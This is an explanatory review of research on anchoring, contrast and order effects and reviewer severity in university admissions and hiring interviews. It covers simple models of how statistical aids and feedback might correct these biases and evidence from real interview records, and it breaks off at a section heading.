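# Can Statistical Aids and Feedback Remove Bias from Human Screening Decisions? The Evidence from Admissions and Hiring

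## Screening decisions, three biases and the aids meant to correct them

When a university or an employer has far more applicants than places, reviewers read files or hold interviews to decide who goes forward. They usually make these screening decisions one after another, each as a score or a yes or no, and their order can affect the outcome. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley's *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (2022), a study of graduate admissions at a large US university, gives the example of an average applicant on the border between admission and rejection. A reviewer who has just read several weak files finds the application refreshing and accepts it, but would have found the same application thin and rejected it after reading several strong ones.

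Several things unrelated to the applicant influence screening decisions, including the order of the files, a number the evaluator happened to see beforehand, and the evaluator's habit of marking high or low. Researchers and institutions have tried to correct for all of these by warning evaluators, or by showing them statistics about their own scoring or a computer's prediction for each candidate. How well these methods work depends partly on how screening is organised.

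### How screening works

More than 5,000 people apply each year to the graduate program that Echterhoff and colleagues studied. Each reviewer reads about fifty files, in whatever order they like, and scores every file from 0 to 3. A committee makes the final decision. Faculty hiring looks similar on a smaller scale. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes small committees that receive well over a hundred applications for one assistant professorship, work under a deadline, and usually read the applications alphabetically or by time of submission.

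Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed the records of two selection processes in Germany. One is for a prestigious study grant, which selects students at weekend workshops with about 48 candidates and eight evaluators. Each evaluator holds twelve interviews, six a day, and rates candidates from 1 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a yes. Three different people rate each candidate (two interviewers and an observer of a group discussion), and a candidate needs at least two yes votes and 23 points in total. The workshops have no quota, so one strong candidate does not take another's place. The other process is at a consulting firm, where interviewers typically see three candidates a day and rate them on a three-point scale. A committee then discusses the ratings, with no fixed cut-off.

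For *BiasEye*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven experienced university reviewers, who described several rounds of reading in which senior students removed the weakest files before professors saw the rest. At least three people scored each applicant in a round, and the university averaged their scores. Some reviewers were told to aim for a suggested mean score. Reviewers had a week or two and fitted the task around their other work, reading a few files at a time or all in one sitting. One reviewer knew that applicants read early might be scored unfairly and tried to go back and correct their scores, but could not promise to catch every mistake.

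### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number or decision on a later judgment. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked an unrelated question, what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25 percent among those who saw it stop at 10. The usual description is that people start from the number they have just considered and adjust too little, though psychologists still disagree about why. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports experiments supporting one explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme.

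In screening, the outside number could be a test score, a colleague's rating or a model's prediction. Information in the file itself can have a similar effect. Some of the reviewers Liu and colleagues interviewed thought that a striking academic record influenced their scores for everything else.

An evaluator's last few decisions can also act as the anchor, and this is the version of the bias that Echterhoff and colleagues set out to correct. The term "anchoring" then covers two opposite effects. In the wheel experiment, estimates move *towards* the anchor, while the borderline applicant's result moves *away* from the preceding files. In another of their examples, a $1,000 T-shirt likewise makes a $100 one look cheap. Liu and colleagues use almost the same illustration of the borderline file but call the effect contrast bias. So a claim that a reviewer is anchored by recent decisions establishes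 only that those decisions matter, not the direction of their effect.

### Order effects

An order effect is any change in a candidate's result caused by their place in the sequence. In a *contrast effect*, evaluators rate a candidate lower after a strong one and higher after a weak one, as in the opening example. In *assimilation*, a rating moves towards the one before it. Radbruch and Schiprowski reasonably consider assimilation unlikely in selection interviews, because interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart.

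*Narrow bracketing* means treating one day's or one batch's candidates as a set that should have the usual mix of good and bad scores. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) looked for it in interviews for a US business school. Their typical case is an interviewer who has already strongly recommended three applicants that day and hesitates to do the same for a fourth, even though the day's applicants are an arbitrary few of the hundreds interviewed that year. The interviewer may feel that a weak candidate is due, may be applying a yearly target to each day separately, or may worry about how four glowing reports in a row will look to the boss.

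Contrast and narrow bracketing are easy to confuse because both hurt the person who follows strong candidates. Contrast makes the evaluator see the candidate as worse, whereas an evaluator who brackets narrowly may see the candidate clearly and still hold back the top score because of the running tally. Both can produce a negative *autocorrelation*, a statistical link between an evaluator's consecutive decisions in which a yes makes the next yes less likely. Finding one therefore doesn't show which bias caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause. Telling an interviewer that there is no daily quota might help with a tally, but it's hard to see how it would help someone to whom the candidate simply looks weak.

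Simonsohn got the interview data for the business-school study through Gino, and doubts later arose about the data in some of Gino's other papers. In September 2023, Simonsohn wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report on their joint work, that the school could no longer check the files against its old records, but that nothing so far indicated tampering.

### Severity and leniency

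Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other evaluators would for the same candidates, and leniency is the reverse. Shuffling the order of applications doesn't correct either one, because an applicant's score still depends on who reads the application. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021), an excerpt from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives an example from asylum law: one US judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent, although cases were assigned to judges at random. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because otherwise the tougher judge might have received weaker cases. Likewise, a reviewer's low admission rate doesn't show severity if that reviewer received weaker applicants.

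### Bias and noise

In everyday speech all of these are biases, but Kahneman and his co-authors use the word more narrowly. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting arcade, where a biased team's shots land close together but off to one side and a noisy team's shots scatter.

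Severity is hard to place in this scheme, and authors classify it differently. Kahneman and his co-authors count differences between lenient and strict raters as noise ("level noise"). Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, counts any persistent tendency of an evaluator as bias and only what changes between occasions as noise. Both classifications can hold, depending on whose errors we mean. A strict reviewer errs in the same direction every time, so strictness is a bias in that reviewer's judgments, but differences between strict and lenient reviewers produce scatter in the admissions office's decisions as a whole.

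Order effects are also partly systematic and partly random. Evaluators err in a predictable way, marking down whoever follows a standout applicant, but chance decides who comes next. Some applicants therefore lose, others gain, and the average score across the pool may hardly change. This makes the problem hard for evaluators to notice. Nobody can show that the sequence caused any one rejection, much as Kahneman argued in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that noise is visible only in the statistics of many judgments.

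The distinction also matters in practice because averaging several evaluators cancels only the errors they do not share. Arbuzov works this out for committees, where twelve people with much the same training can give a very steady average that is nearly as biased as one person's. Order effects should average out if three reviewers read in different orders, but if all three work down the same alphabetical list, each applicant has the same neighbours every time and the average will keep much of the error.

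### The remedies

The cheapest remedy is a *general warning*, a briefing or on-screen note explaining that the bias exists and how to resist it. The study grant's workshop organisers tried this in early 2023 by adding a short explanation of contrast effects to the briefing that evaluators hear before the interviews. Because such a warning contains nothing about the individual evaluator, an evaluator may well conclude that it applies to colleagues instead.

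With *severity feedback*, evaluators learn how strict or lenient their own past scores were compared with others'. For example, an admissions office might tell a reviewer that they accept one file in ten, while colleagues with comparable files accept one in four. Feedback could also cover order effects. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing reviewers a running estimate of how strongly their recent decisions are affecting them.

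A *statistical aid* is a number computed from data that the evaluator sees while deciding, such as a predicted score, a base rate or a comparison with similar applicants. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe one in use at a highly selective US university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. The score represented the applicant's chance of admission, as predicted by a model trained on past decisions, and the officers were free to ignore it. Such a model predicts what earlier officers would have done, so it can repeat their errors. The BiasEye system of Liu and colleagues instead uses the reviewer's own earlier scores to show what they would imply for each file, so the reviewer can spot inconsistencies.

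Researchers often measure how far people follow such a number by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first judgment toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A reviewer who starts at 5, sees a prediction of 9 and settles on 6 has moved a quarter of the distance, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A statistical aid is also an outside number, so it can act as an anchor. Whether that helps depends on whether the number is better than the judgment it replaces.

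The remaining remedies change the procedure rather than the evaluator. An institution can re-order the candidates, add independent assessments, adjust scores afterwards, or flag suspicious decisions for a second look. Radbruch and Schiprowski, for example, simulate a schedule that avoids putting similar candidates back to back, because contrast is stronger between similar people. The tool that Mohammadi and colleagues audited also re-orders the pile, but it is meant to get promising CVs read early, and a committee that reads the best files first could still judge the middling ones against them. Procedural changes have the advantage of not requiring evaluators to notice their own bias and correct for it by the right amount.

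### What it would mean to remove a bias

A remedy can succeed in three different senses, and studies differ in which one they test.

The most direct test of an aid is whether the measured bias shrinks, but it can easily shrink for bad reasons. An interviewer who gives everyone a 6 shows no order effect but is useless. The measure may also pick up something other than bias. Echterhoff and colleagues use the correlation between the current decision and the number of files since the reviewer's last acceptance. The correlation is negative, so a long run of rejections tends to be followed by another rejection. This is the reverse of what the borderline example would suggest, and a mixture of strict and lenient reviewers could produce it even if no file influenced the next.

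Decisions may also move closer to an *independent standard*, a measure of a candidate's quality that does not depend on the evaluator under study. Good independent standards are scarce. Radbruch and Schiprowski use the ratings that the same candidate received from the other two evaluators, who had seen different people beforehand. Echterhoff and colleagues use the committee's final decision, which is less independent because the committee relies on the reviewers' recommendations. Later performance can be observed only for candidates who were accepted. Lee and colleagues point out that selective admissions has no single correct answer, because the university is assembling a class that has to serve several competing goals.

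Final admissions and hires may also change. Under the study grant's rules, raising a rating from 7 to 8 adds a yes vote, but raising it from 5 to 6 does not. Even an added vote may not change the result, which also depends on the other two ratings. Partly for this reason, Lee and colleagues built their experiment around final decisions. They randomly showed officers a score from one of two similarly accurate models and checked whether the more favourable score led to more admissions. This test requires no judgement about who deserved a place, so a change it detects in who gets in is not necessarily an improvement.

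The tests can give conflicting results within one study. When Echterhoff and colleagues used a model to correct past admission decisions, agreement with the committee rose by about 2 percent, while their measure of bias barely moved, from −0.25 to −0.24. Bias can also appear to fall while the ranking of applicants stays the same. Suppose feedback persuades a strict reviewer to add one point to every score. The gap between that reviewer and the others narrows, but the reviewer still ranks the applicants in the same order, mistakes included, and only applicants who were one point short could get a different result.

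## What theory predicts when a biased evaluator is shown a number

A prediction for each applicant can change the order in which a reviewer ranks them, whereas adding one point to every score cannot. To see how, we can model the reviewer's error and then the prediction's effect on it.

### One evaluator, one aid

Suppose each candidate has a true quality q on a scale from 1 to 10. Before looking at any aid, the evaluator forms a private judgment J:

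J = q + s − c × (p − m)

Here s is the evaluator's severity shift (negative for a strict evaluator), p is the previous candidate's quality, m is the average quality of all candidates, and c is the strength of the contrast effect. The evaluator then sees the aid's score A and settles on a final judgment F, moving toward the aid by the weight of advice w:

F = (1 − w) × J + w × A

Suppose a reviewer who marks one point low sees a candidate of quality 6 right after one who was two points above average. With c = 0.25, the candidate loses one point to severity and half a point to contrast, so the reviewer's own judgment J is 4.5. If the reviewer then moves halfway to the aid's number (w = 0.5), the final score F is 5.75 when the aid shows 7 and 4.75 when it shows 5.

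Subtracting q from both sides of the second formula gives the errors:

F − q = (1 − w) × (J − q) + w × (A − q)

So the evaluator's bias, from both severity and contrast, shrinks to a share 1 − w of its original size, but the final score also includes a share w of the aid's error. In the first case, the aid is one point too high and the reviewer is 1.5 points too low, so the errors partly cancel. In the second case, both are too low, and the final score is still 1.25 points too low.

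Even the second score is more accurate than the reviewer's own. An aid with a smaller error than the evaluator's improves the judgment at any w above zero. An aid with a larger error can also help if it errs in the opposite direction and the evaluator doesn't give it too much weight. A score of 9 would be three points too high, twice the reviewer's own error, but moving halfway to it would give 6.75, which is closer to the truth than 4.5. That aid makes the judgment worse only when w is above two thirds.

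The score of 5 could easily come from an aid that learned from this reviewer's own past scores, as BiasEye does. Its scores would include the reviewer's strictness but no contrast effect. The final score of 4.75 is then the true score of 6 minus the full point of strictness and a quarter point of contrast, which is half the original contrast effect. Such an aid can make a reviewer more consistent, but it can't make a strict reviewer less strict.

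When everyone on a panel sees the same aid, any error in the aid can affect all their ratings, and averaging cannot remove it. Suppose three reviewers misjudge a candidate by −1.5, +0.5 and +1, so their average is exactly right. If all three see an aid that is one point too high and each moves their rating halfway toward it, their errors become −0.25, +0.75 and +1. They now agree much more closely, but their average is half a point too high.

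If the evaluator's errors and the aid's errors are unrelated, the best weight w to give the number is the evaluator's average squared error divided by the sum of both average squared errors. With typical errors of 1.5 for the evaluator and 1 for the aid, w is 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. But evaluators have to guess their own error, and those who don't notice a bias will leave it out of the guess. An evaluator who believes their typical error is only 0.5 would choose a w of 0.2 and keep four fifths of the bias.

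The formula also assumes that w is the same whether the aid is above or below the reviewer's own score, which may not be true. A reviewer who would privately give a 5 might see aids of 7 and 3 equally often. If the reviewer moves halfway to the aid each time, the scores average 5. If the reviewer moves halfway only when the aid is lower and otherwise ignores it, the average drops to 4.5, and a neutral aid has made a strict reviewer stricter. Experiments can measure how much weight people give the aid in practice.

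### Strictness that comes after the score

The discussion so far treats severity as scoring candidates too low, but a reviewer can also be severe by setting a higher bar. Suppose most colleagues accept anyone they judge to be 5.5 or better. One strict reviewer uses the same bar but scores everyone a point too low. Another judges every candidate's quality correctly but requires 6.5. If we ignore contrast effects, these two reviewers make identical decisions without an aid, since both accept only candidates whose true quality is 6.5 or more.

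If both reviewers see an accurate aid and move halfway toward its prediction, the low scorer's estimate for a candidate of quality 6.2 rises from 5.2 to 5.7, and the low scorer accepts. The other reviewer already estimated 6.2, so the aid changes nothing and the candidate still falls short of 6.5. Even full adoption of a perfect prediction (w = 1) would not change the outcome for the second reviewer's candidates, because an aid corrects estimates of quality and this reviewer's estimates were already right.

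In principle, this helps distinguish severity in the scores from severity in the bar. If an accurate aid brings strict and lenient reviewers closer together, some of the severity was in the scores. If it doesn't, either the severity is in the bar or the reviewers are ignoring the aid, and we need to know w to tell which. The study grant further blurs the distinction by counting a rating of 8 as a yes vote. An interviewer may know that a candidate is better than most but still reserve the 8 for someone exceptional. Feedback about how often colleagues give an 8 addresses that habit, unlike a prediction about one candidate.

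### Why an outside number pulls

The formula for F assumes that the evaluator has formed a judgment, J, before seeing the number. But evaluators often see the number from the start, as the admissions officers studied by Lee and colleagues did, and may never form a private J to move away from. The number's effect then depends on how anchoring works. Psychologists have at least three accounts of anchoring, each with its own remedy.

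The oldest explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. In the version that *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* attributes to Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, people start at the anchor and consider values further and further from it until one seems plausible enough. A reviewer who thinks anything from 5 to 7 would be fair for a file stops at 7 when coming down from a displayed 9, and at 5 when coming up from a 2. If this is right, more time and effort should help evaluators. Clearer criteria should help too, because they narrow the plausible range and so bring the two stopping points closer together.

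The evidence for this account has weakened. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe an experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman that is hard to reconcile with it. One group estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, and the researchers chose a low value that only 15 percent of the group had gone below. They then asked other people whether the true height was above or below that value, and far more than 15 percent said below. These people had not yet made an estimate, so they had nothing to adjust. More recently, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (December 2025), tested the prediction that people with less time stay closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. They proposed discarding the model in its current form, although they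 still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising approach.

On the second account, *selective accessibility*, the anchor changes what comes to mind. Chapman and Johnson give the example of valuing a bus trip. After a low number, people think of a crowded city bus with hard plastic seats, and after a high one, a touring coach with reclining chairs. In an experiment by Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, people who had just considered whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C were quicker to recognise words like "cold" and "snow", and those who had considered 20°C were quicker with "hot" and "sun". On this view, a reviewer who sees a score of 9 would notice an applicant's prize and skim past a gap in the transcript.

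The second account suggests a remedy. Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring weakened when they prompted people to think of ways in which the item differed from the anchor. Prompting them for similarities had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of those. An admissions office could ask anyone who sees a high prediction to first write down a reason for a lower one. Simply asking reviewers to think harder might backfire. When Chapman and Johnson had people dwell on an item's features beforehand, anchoring grew stronger, perhaps because people then had more features consistent with the anchor to draw on. Insufficient adjustment would suggest nearly the opposite. However, Adam Harris and others reported failures in 2019 to replicate one of the second account's key results.

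The third account, *scale distortion*, comes from Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon. It holds that the anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean, not the reviewer's impression of the candidate. *Variations on anchoring* (2019) gives the example of temperature. After people consider 102°F, a moderate temperature feels lower on the scale than it otherwise would, so they need a larger number to describe the same mild weather. Similarly, a 6 may seem low next to a 9, so a reviewer with a middling opinion writes 7. If so, institutions should address the scale itself, for example by describing what each point means or by asking reviewers to compare candidates instead of scoring them.

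*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports a result that this theory does not easily explain. Anchors still affected people's estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, while the number they had considered immediately before had little effect. But anchoring disappeared in the two studies where Röseler and colleagues had people answer on a visual scale or choose between two options, so the effect may depend heavily on how people give their answers. The evidence does not settle which of the three accounts is right. A cautious institution would choose a remedy that makes sense under more than one of them, and the obvious candidate is recording a judgment before showing the number, because this guarantees that there is a J.

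An evaluator has also just considered their own last score, and all three accounts imply that it should pull the next score *towards* it. *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009) found that when people priced a series of items, their prices drifted towards the previous answer. So the c in the model may well be the net result of two opposing effects. If contrast alone would give 0.35 and the pull of the last score takes off 0.10, c is 0.25. Hiding earlier scores from the reviewer might remove the pull but leave the contrast, which would make the order effect worse.

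### Why the previous candidate matters

So far c is only a label for the fact that the previous candidate matters. Radbruch and Schiprowski put a model of memory behind it. They write the value that an interviewer places on a candidate as

V = q + σ(q, n) × (q − n)

The *norm* n is the level of quality the interviewer has in mind for comparison. The factor σ (sigma) measures how strongly the gap between candidate and norm catches the interviewer's attention. It is zero when there is no gap, grows as the gap widens and then levels off. Candidates therefore lose points if they are below the norm and gain points if they are above it.

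Interviewers form the norm by *associative recall*, in which the present situation brings similar past situations to mind. The norm is a weighted average over earlier candidates. Each candidate's weight is their similarity to the current interview divided by the total similarity of all earlier candidates. Similarity covers closeness in time and shared traits such as gender or field of study. Because the weights add up to one, a very similar candidate reduces the weight on the others, which psychologists call interference. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite a study of drivers who remembered well where they had parked until they parked somewhere else.

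When they fitted the model to the study grant's ratings, the norm for the fourth candidate in a sequence was 72 percent the third candidate, 22 percent the second and 6 percent the first. If the first three candidates have qualities of 6, 5 and 8, the norm is about 7.2, and with a σ of 0.2 a fourth candidate of quality 6 gets a rating of about 5.75. If the first and third candidates swap places, the norm falls to 5.9 and the fourth candidate's rating rises to about 6. The c in the simple model is roughly σ times the previous candidate's weight.

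The idea comes from the theory of consumer choice in *Memory, Attention, and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020). In its example, a thirsty traveller at an airport for the first time remembers what water costs downtown and is shocked by the price, while a seasoned traveller remembers other airports and buys the bottle. The valuation in this theory starts from the norm, not from the candidate or good itself: V = n + σ(q, n) × (q − n). Small gaps between the two go unnoticed, so the judgment stays close to the norm (assimilation), while large gaps provoke an exaggerated reaction (contrast). Radbruch and Schiprowski start from the candidate instead, because they thought assimilation unlikely in interviews. They also tried the original version, which fitted slightly worse because it predicted small assimilation effects that were not in the data.

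Their model explains only part of the decline in the effect over a sequence of interviews. With the decay they estimated, the previous candidate makes up the whole norm for the second interview, 77 percent for the third and 72 percent for the fourth, and the share then settles near 70 percent. But in the study grant's records, the effect falls by about two thirds between the first interviews of a sequence and the last. Something else must reduce it, perhaps a sense of the general standard that interviewers develop as they go and that the formula leaves out.

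A rival explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. People tend to think that a fair coin is more likely to produce HTHTH than HHHHT, though the two are equally likely. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) applies this idea to asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A judge who has just seen a strong case expects the next one to be weaker, and that expectation tips the decision when the merits are unclear. This bias exists before the evaluator sees the new case, whereas contrast arises only when the evaluator can compare the two cases. Because a judge's expectations can't be observed directly, the two explanations may be impossible to tell apart from decisions alone.

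In the model, narrow bracketing makes the day's tally act after F, just as a strict bar does. A prediction about the candidate therefore doesn't change the tally's effect.

Chen and colleagues show that the last *two* decisions can help separate these explanations. The table gives the chance of a yes on the current case relative to the chance after two refusals in a row.

| Explanation | After two yeses | After a no, then a yes | After a yes, then a no |
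|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | lowest | lower | slightly lower |
| Contrast with the last case only | lower | equally low | unchanged |
| Contrast with the last two cases | lowest | lower | slightly lower |
| A quota or running tally | lowest | lower | equally low |

A tally depends only on the number of yeses, not their order. But the first and third rows are the same, so Chen and colleagues cannot rule out contrast, although they favour the gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski favour contrast for interviews, partly because a previous candidate's analytical skill affects the next candidate's analytical score more than the score for leadership and teamwork. A general feeling that a weak candidate is due would not produce that pattern.

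### When order dependence is reasonable

The remaining explanation involves no mistake in reasoning. An interviewer who isn't sure how good this year's pool is can learn about it from the candidates. Suppose the interviewer expects an average quality of 6, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from four earlier candidates. After seeing a candidate of quality 8, the interviewer's best estimate of the average rises to (4 × 6 + 8) / 5, or 6.4, which raises the bar for the next candidate. If the belief were as firm as if it came from twenty-four earlier candidates, the estimate would rise only to 6.08.

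Raising the bar in this way is unfair to the next candidate, who faces a higher one than the first, even though it involves no error in reasoning and an economist would not call it a bias. Evaluators can avoid this by setting one bar for everyone once they have all the evidence. The study grant allows this because evaluators finalise their provisional ratings after the last interview. Its selection criteria are also well defined, so they have less to learn.

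Rational learning predicts that the order of earlier candidates should not matter, because an average doesn't depend on order, and that experienced interviewers should react less than new ones. In the interview records, the previous candidate counts for far more than the others, and experience from earlier workshops makes no difference. Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the standard version of rational learning cannot explain the previous candidate's influence, though they allow that a version with fading memory could explain some of it. Learning is a more plausible explanation for a second, weaker effect in the same records, in which interviewers mark a candidate down when the whole group they saw was strong, including people they met afterwards. Interviewers may be revising their standard at the end, but an implicit target for the number of yeses would explain this effect just as well.

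### Which remedy fits which mechanism

*Information* about the bias should work best when the bias comes from a mistaken belief. An interviewer can be told that the order is random, or how many top scores the whole season is likely to bring. Contrast is harder to correct this way, because knowing about it doesn't tell the interviewer how much to adjust. In the example from the start of this section, the right correction is half a point, so a reviewer who adds a full point turns a score that was half a point too low into one that is half a point too high.

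Better information about the *candidate* can reduce bias from the gambler's fallacy even if the evaluator's false belief remains. The evaluator blends a mistaken expectation with what the interview reveals. If the expectation is one point too low and gets a quarter of the weight, the candidate's score falls by 0.25 points. A longer interview or a work sample that cuts that weight to a tenth reduces the loss to 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues make this point about effort as well as information. A statistical aid would help in the same way, by adding evidence. The gain is less certain under associative recall, because an interviewer can have accurate information about a candidate and still compare them with the wrong person.

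Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that a decision-maker understands chance perfectly well but avoids long runs of approvals so as not to look soft to supervisors who don't understand it. In that case, training the evaluator would not solve the problem, and the supervisors would need the briefing.

Theory gives mixed support for *spacing* interviews out. If the bias comes from the gambler's fallacy, a pause should help, and Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicting coin flips showed less of the fallacy after the coin had been allowed to "rest". The prediction of the associative-recall model is less clear, because if similarity fades exponentially with time, a break weakens every memory by the same proportion and leaves the shares in the norm unchanged. In the records, the effect is weaker after longer breaks, so either memory fades in some other way or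 a more general standard comes back to mind during the pause. If interviewers bracket narrowly, splitting the work into more sittings could even do harm. At an acceptance rate of 30 percent, an interviewer who treats twelve candidates as a set expects three or four yeses and can tolerate some variation, but one who treats three as a set expects about one and has less room for it.

*Re-ordering* candidates so that dissimilar ones follow each other helps mainly when evaluators rely on associative recall. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate that the previous candidate accounts for 92 percent of the norm when they are more similar to the current candidate than the candidate two places back is, and 47 percent when they are less similar. Re-ordering should not correct bias that comes from keeping a tally, or from a simple belief that good and bad candidates alternate.

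An *outside benchmark* is a fixed point of comparison, such as a set of sample files with agreed scores. It gives an evaluator who is still learning the standard information they would otherwise have to infer from the first few candidates. Under associative recall, both the benchmark and the last candidate can influence the evaluator's norm. If the benchmark makes up a share b of the norm, the order effect shrinks to 1 − b of its size, the same arithmetic as with the weight of advice. The evaluator would still exaggerate gaps from the norm, but this does not change the candidates' ranking if the norm is the same for all of them. Sample files can also show a strict reviewer what standard colleagues use, which no prediction about a single candidate can do.

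## Order effects in records of real interviews and file reviews

How much a remedy can achieve depends on how large the bias is in decisions about real candidates. Universities and employers keep records of these decisions, but a low rating after a strong candidate is weak evidence of bias, because the second candidate may have been weaker. To separate bias from real differences, a researcher needs candidates to be evaluated in an order unrelated to their quality, and an independent measure of each candidate's quality.

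### How a record can reveal an order effect

When candidates are seen in random order, those who follow a strong candidate are on average as good as those who follow a weak one, so any gap between their ratings must come from the sequence. Radbruch and Schiprowski (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) found two organisations whose scheduling is close to random although nobody designed it as an experiment, which researchers call *quasi-random assignment*. The study grant gives candidates and evaluators numbers without regard to quality, and a fixed timetable turns the numbers into appointments. At the consulting firm, the HR department fills slots by location, application date and type of position, and tries to give every female candidate one female interviewer. The researchers therefore compared only candidates for the same type of position, in the same place and year, and adjusted for gender.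 The quality of one candidate did not predict the quality of the next in either organisation.

Radbruch and Schiprowski compare each interviewer's rating with a standard, the average of the candidate's other two ratings. The two agree only moderately, with a correlation of 0.36 for the study grant and 0.25 at the firm, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Two referees reading the same paper for a leading economics journal agree about as well. School grades would be a worse standard, because the grant considers only the top 2.5 percent of school leavers, whose grades hardly differ. The interviewer also must not influence the other two ratings. Evaluators don't discuss candidates before the final meeting, and no two of them see the same pair of candidates in the same order. The researchers also checked whether an interviewer's traits affected the other two ratings. Women gave higher ratings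 than men, for instance, but candidates who met a female interviewer were not rated differently by the other two.

Comparing each decision with the interviewer's own average can also create a false order effect. Suppose an interviewer says yes to exactly four of twelve candidates, in random order. After a yes, three of the remaining eleven decisions are yeses (27 percent), and after a no, four of eleven are (36 percent). The comparison would therefore show a gap of nine percentage points without any bias. Ignoring the average would make the order effect look too small, because lenient interviewers are more likely to follow one yes with another. Radbruch and Schiprowski, like Chen and colleagues, largely avoided both problems by leaving the decision they were trying to explain out of each evaluator's average. Radbruch and Schiprowski also registered their main hypothesis and regressions before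 they opened the study grant's data.

### The previous candidate's influence

The study grant's records cover 29,466 interviews with 14,733 candidates between 2013 and 2017, and the firm's records cover 8,423 interviews between 2017 and 2022. In both, candidates got lower ratings when the same interviewer's other candidates were better, and the candidate immediately before them had the largest effect. In the study grant data, the previous candidate had about three times as much effect as the average other candidate.

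Radbruch and Schiprowski compared the effect of the previous candidate's quality with the effect of the candidate's own. In the study grant, a rise of one standard deviation in the previous candidate's quality hurt a candidate about a quarter as much as an equal drop in their own (about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average). At the firm, it hurt nearly half as much. The other two evaluators' ratings are a noisy measure of quality, which makes both effects look smaller than they are, so the ratio is more informative than either figure alone. The ratio hardly changed when the researchers measured quality in other ways.

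The effect also appears in the votes. Interviewers for the study grant voted yes for 37 percent of candidates, and a candidate who followed a yes was about 6 percentage points less likely to get one, a drop of 15 percent. At the firm, interviewers recommended hiring 31 percent, and the drop was about 13 points, or 40 percent. For a study grant applicant, the drop is about as large as the effect of drawing an interviewer one standard deviation stricter than average. For an applicant to the firm, it is about as large as the effect of drawing an interviewer two standard deviations stricter.

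A gap of 6 points means that the sequence reversed fewer than 6 percent of the votes. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the share reversed: 2 × b × a × (1 − a), where b is the size of the gap and a is the usual share of yeses. After a yes, the chance of another falls below a by b × (1 − a), and after a no it rises above a by b × a. Multiplying each shift by how often it occurs gives b × a × (1 − a) both times, once for wrongly lost yeses and once for wrongly gained ones, and the formula adds the two. The result is about 2.7 percent of votes for the study grant, where b = 0.057 and a = 0.37, and about 5.5 percent for the firm.

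Interview order changes few individual votes, but those changes can still decide who gets in. Two of a candidate's three assessments can follow someone else's interview. The third is a group discussion at the study grant, and at the firm each candidate has one interview that is the first of the day. If one of the two preceding candidates got a yes, the chance of admission to the study grant fell by 4.3 percentage points from an average of 25 percent. At the firm, the chance of an offer fell from an average of 29 percent by 6.3 points according to the working paper's text, or 6.9 according to its table. Both drops are roughly a fifth of the average. So three assessments are too few for the errors to cancel out, and the study grant's practice of finalising ratings after the last interview did not prevent them.

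### When the effect is stronger or weaker

The effect is strongest early in a sequence. In the study grant, a yes lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points in the second and third interviews and by about 3 points in the last three. At the firm, the drop was 15 points in the second interview and 9 in the third. This pattern accounts for most of the difference between the two organisations, since the firm's interviewers see only three candidates a day and never reach the later interviews, where the effect is weaker.

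The effect was weaker after breaks. When at least an hour separated two interviews for the study grant, the effect was about half as large, and overnight it almost vanished. At the firm, the last candidate of one interview day had no influence on the first candidate of the next. However, nearly every workshop follows the same timetable, so long breaks come at the same points in the sequence and some of the difference may be due to position. Elapsed time also seems to matter less than whether another interview took place in between. When the gap was between 45 and 90 minutes, a candidate seen immediately before had more influence than one seen two interviews back, although the same amount of time had passed.

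A yes to the previous candidate also lowers the current candidate's chances more when the two are similar. Radbruch and Schiprowski counted how many of four traits two candidates shared: gender, field of study, migration background and being the first in the family to study. A yes to the previous candidate reduced the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points when the previous candidate was more similar to the current one than the candidate two places earlier was, and by about 2 points when the previous candidate was less similar.

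At the firm, too, interviewers with a dozen days of interviewing experience showed the same order effect as newcomers. Age, extra training and managerial responsibility did not reduce it either. All the firm's interviewers have professional training and follow a highly standardised procedure, but the effect is larger there than in the study grant, where about half of the evaluators have taken a two-day course.

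### Contrast, learning or expecting a change of luck

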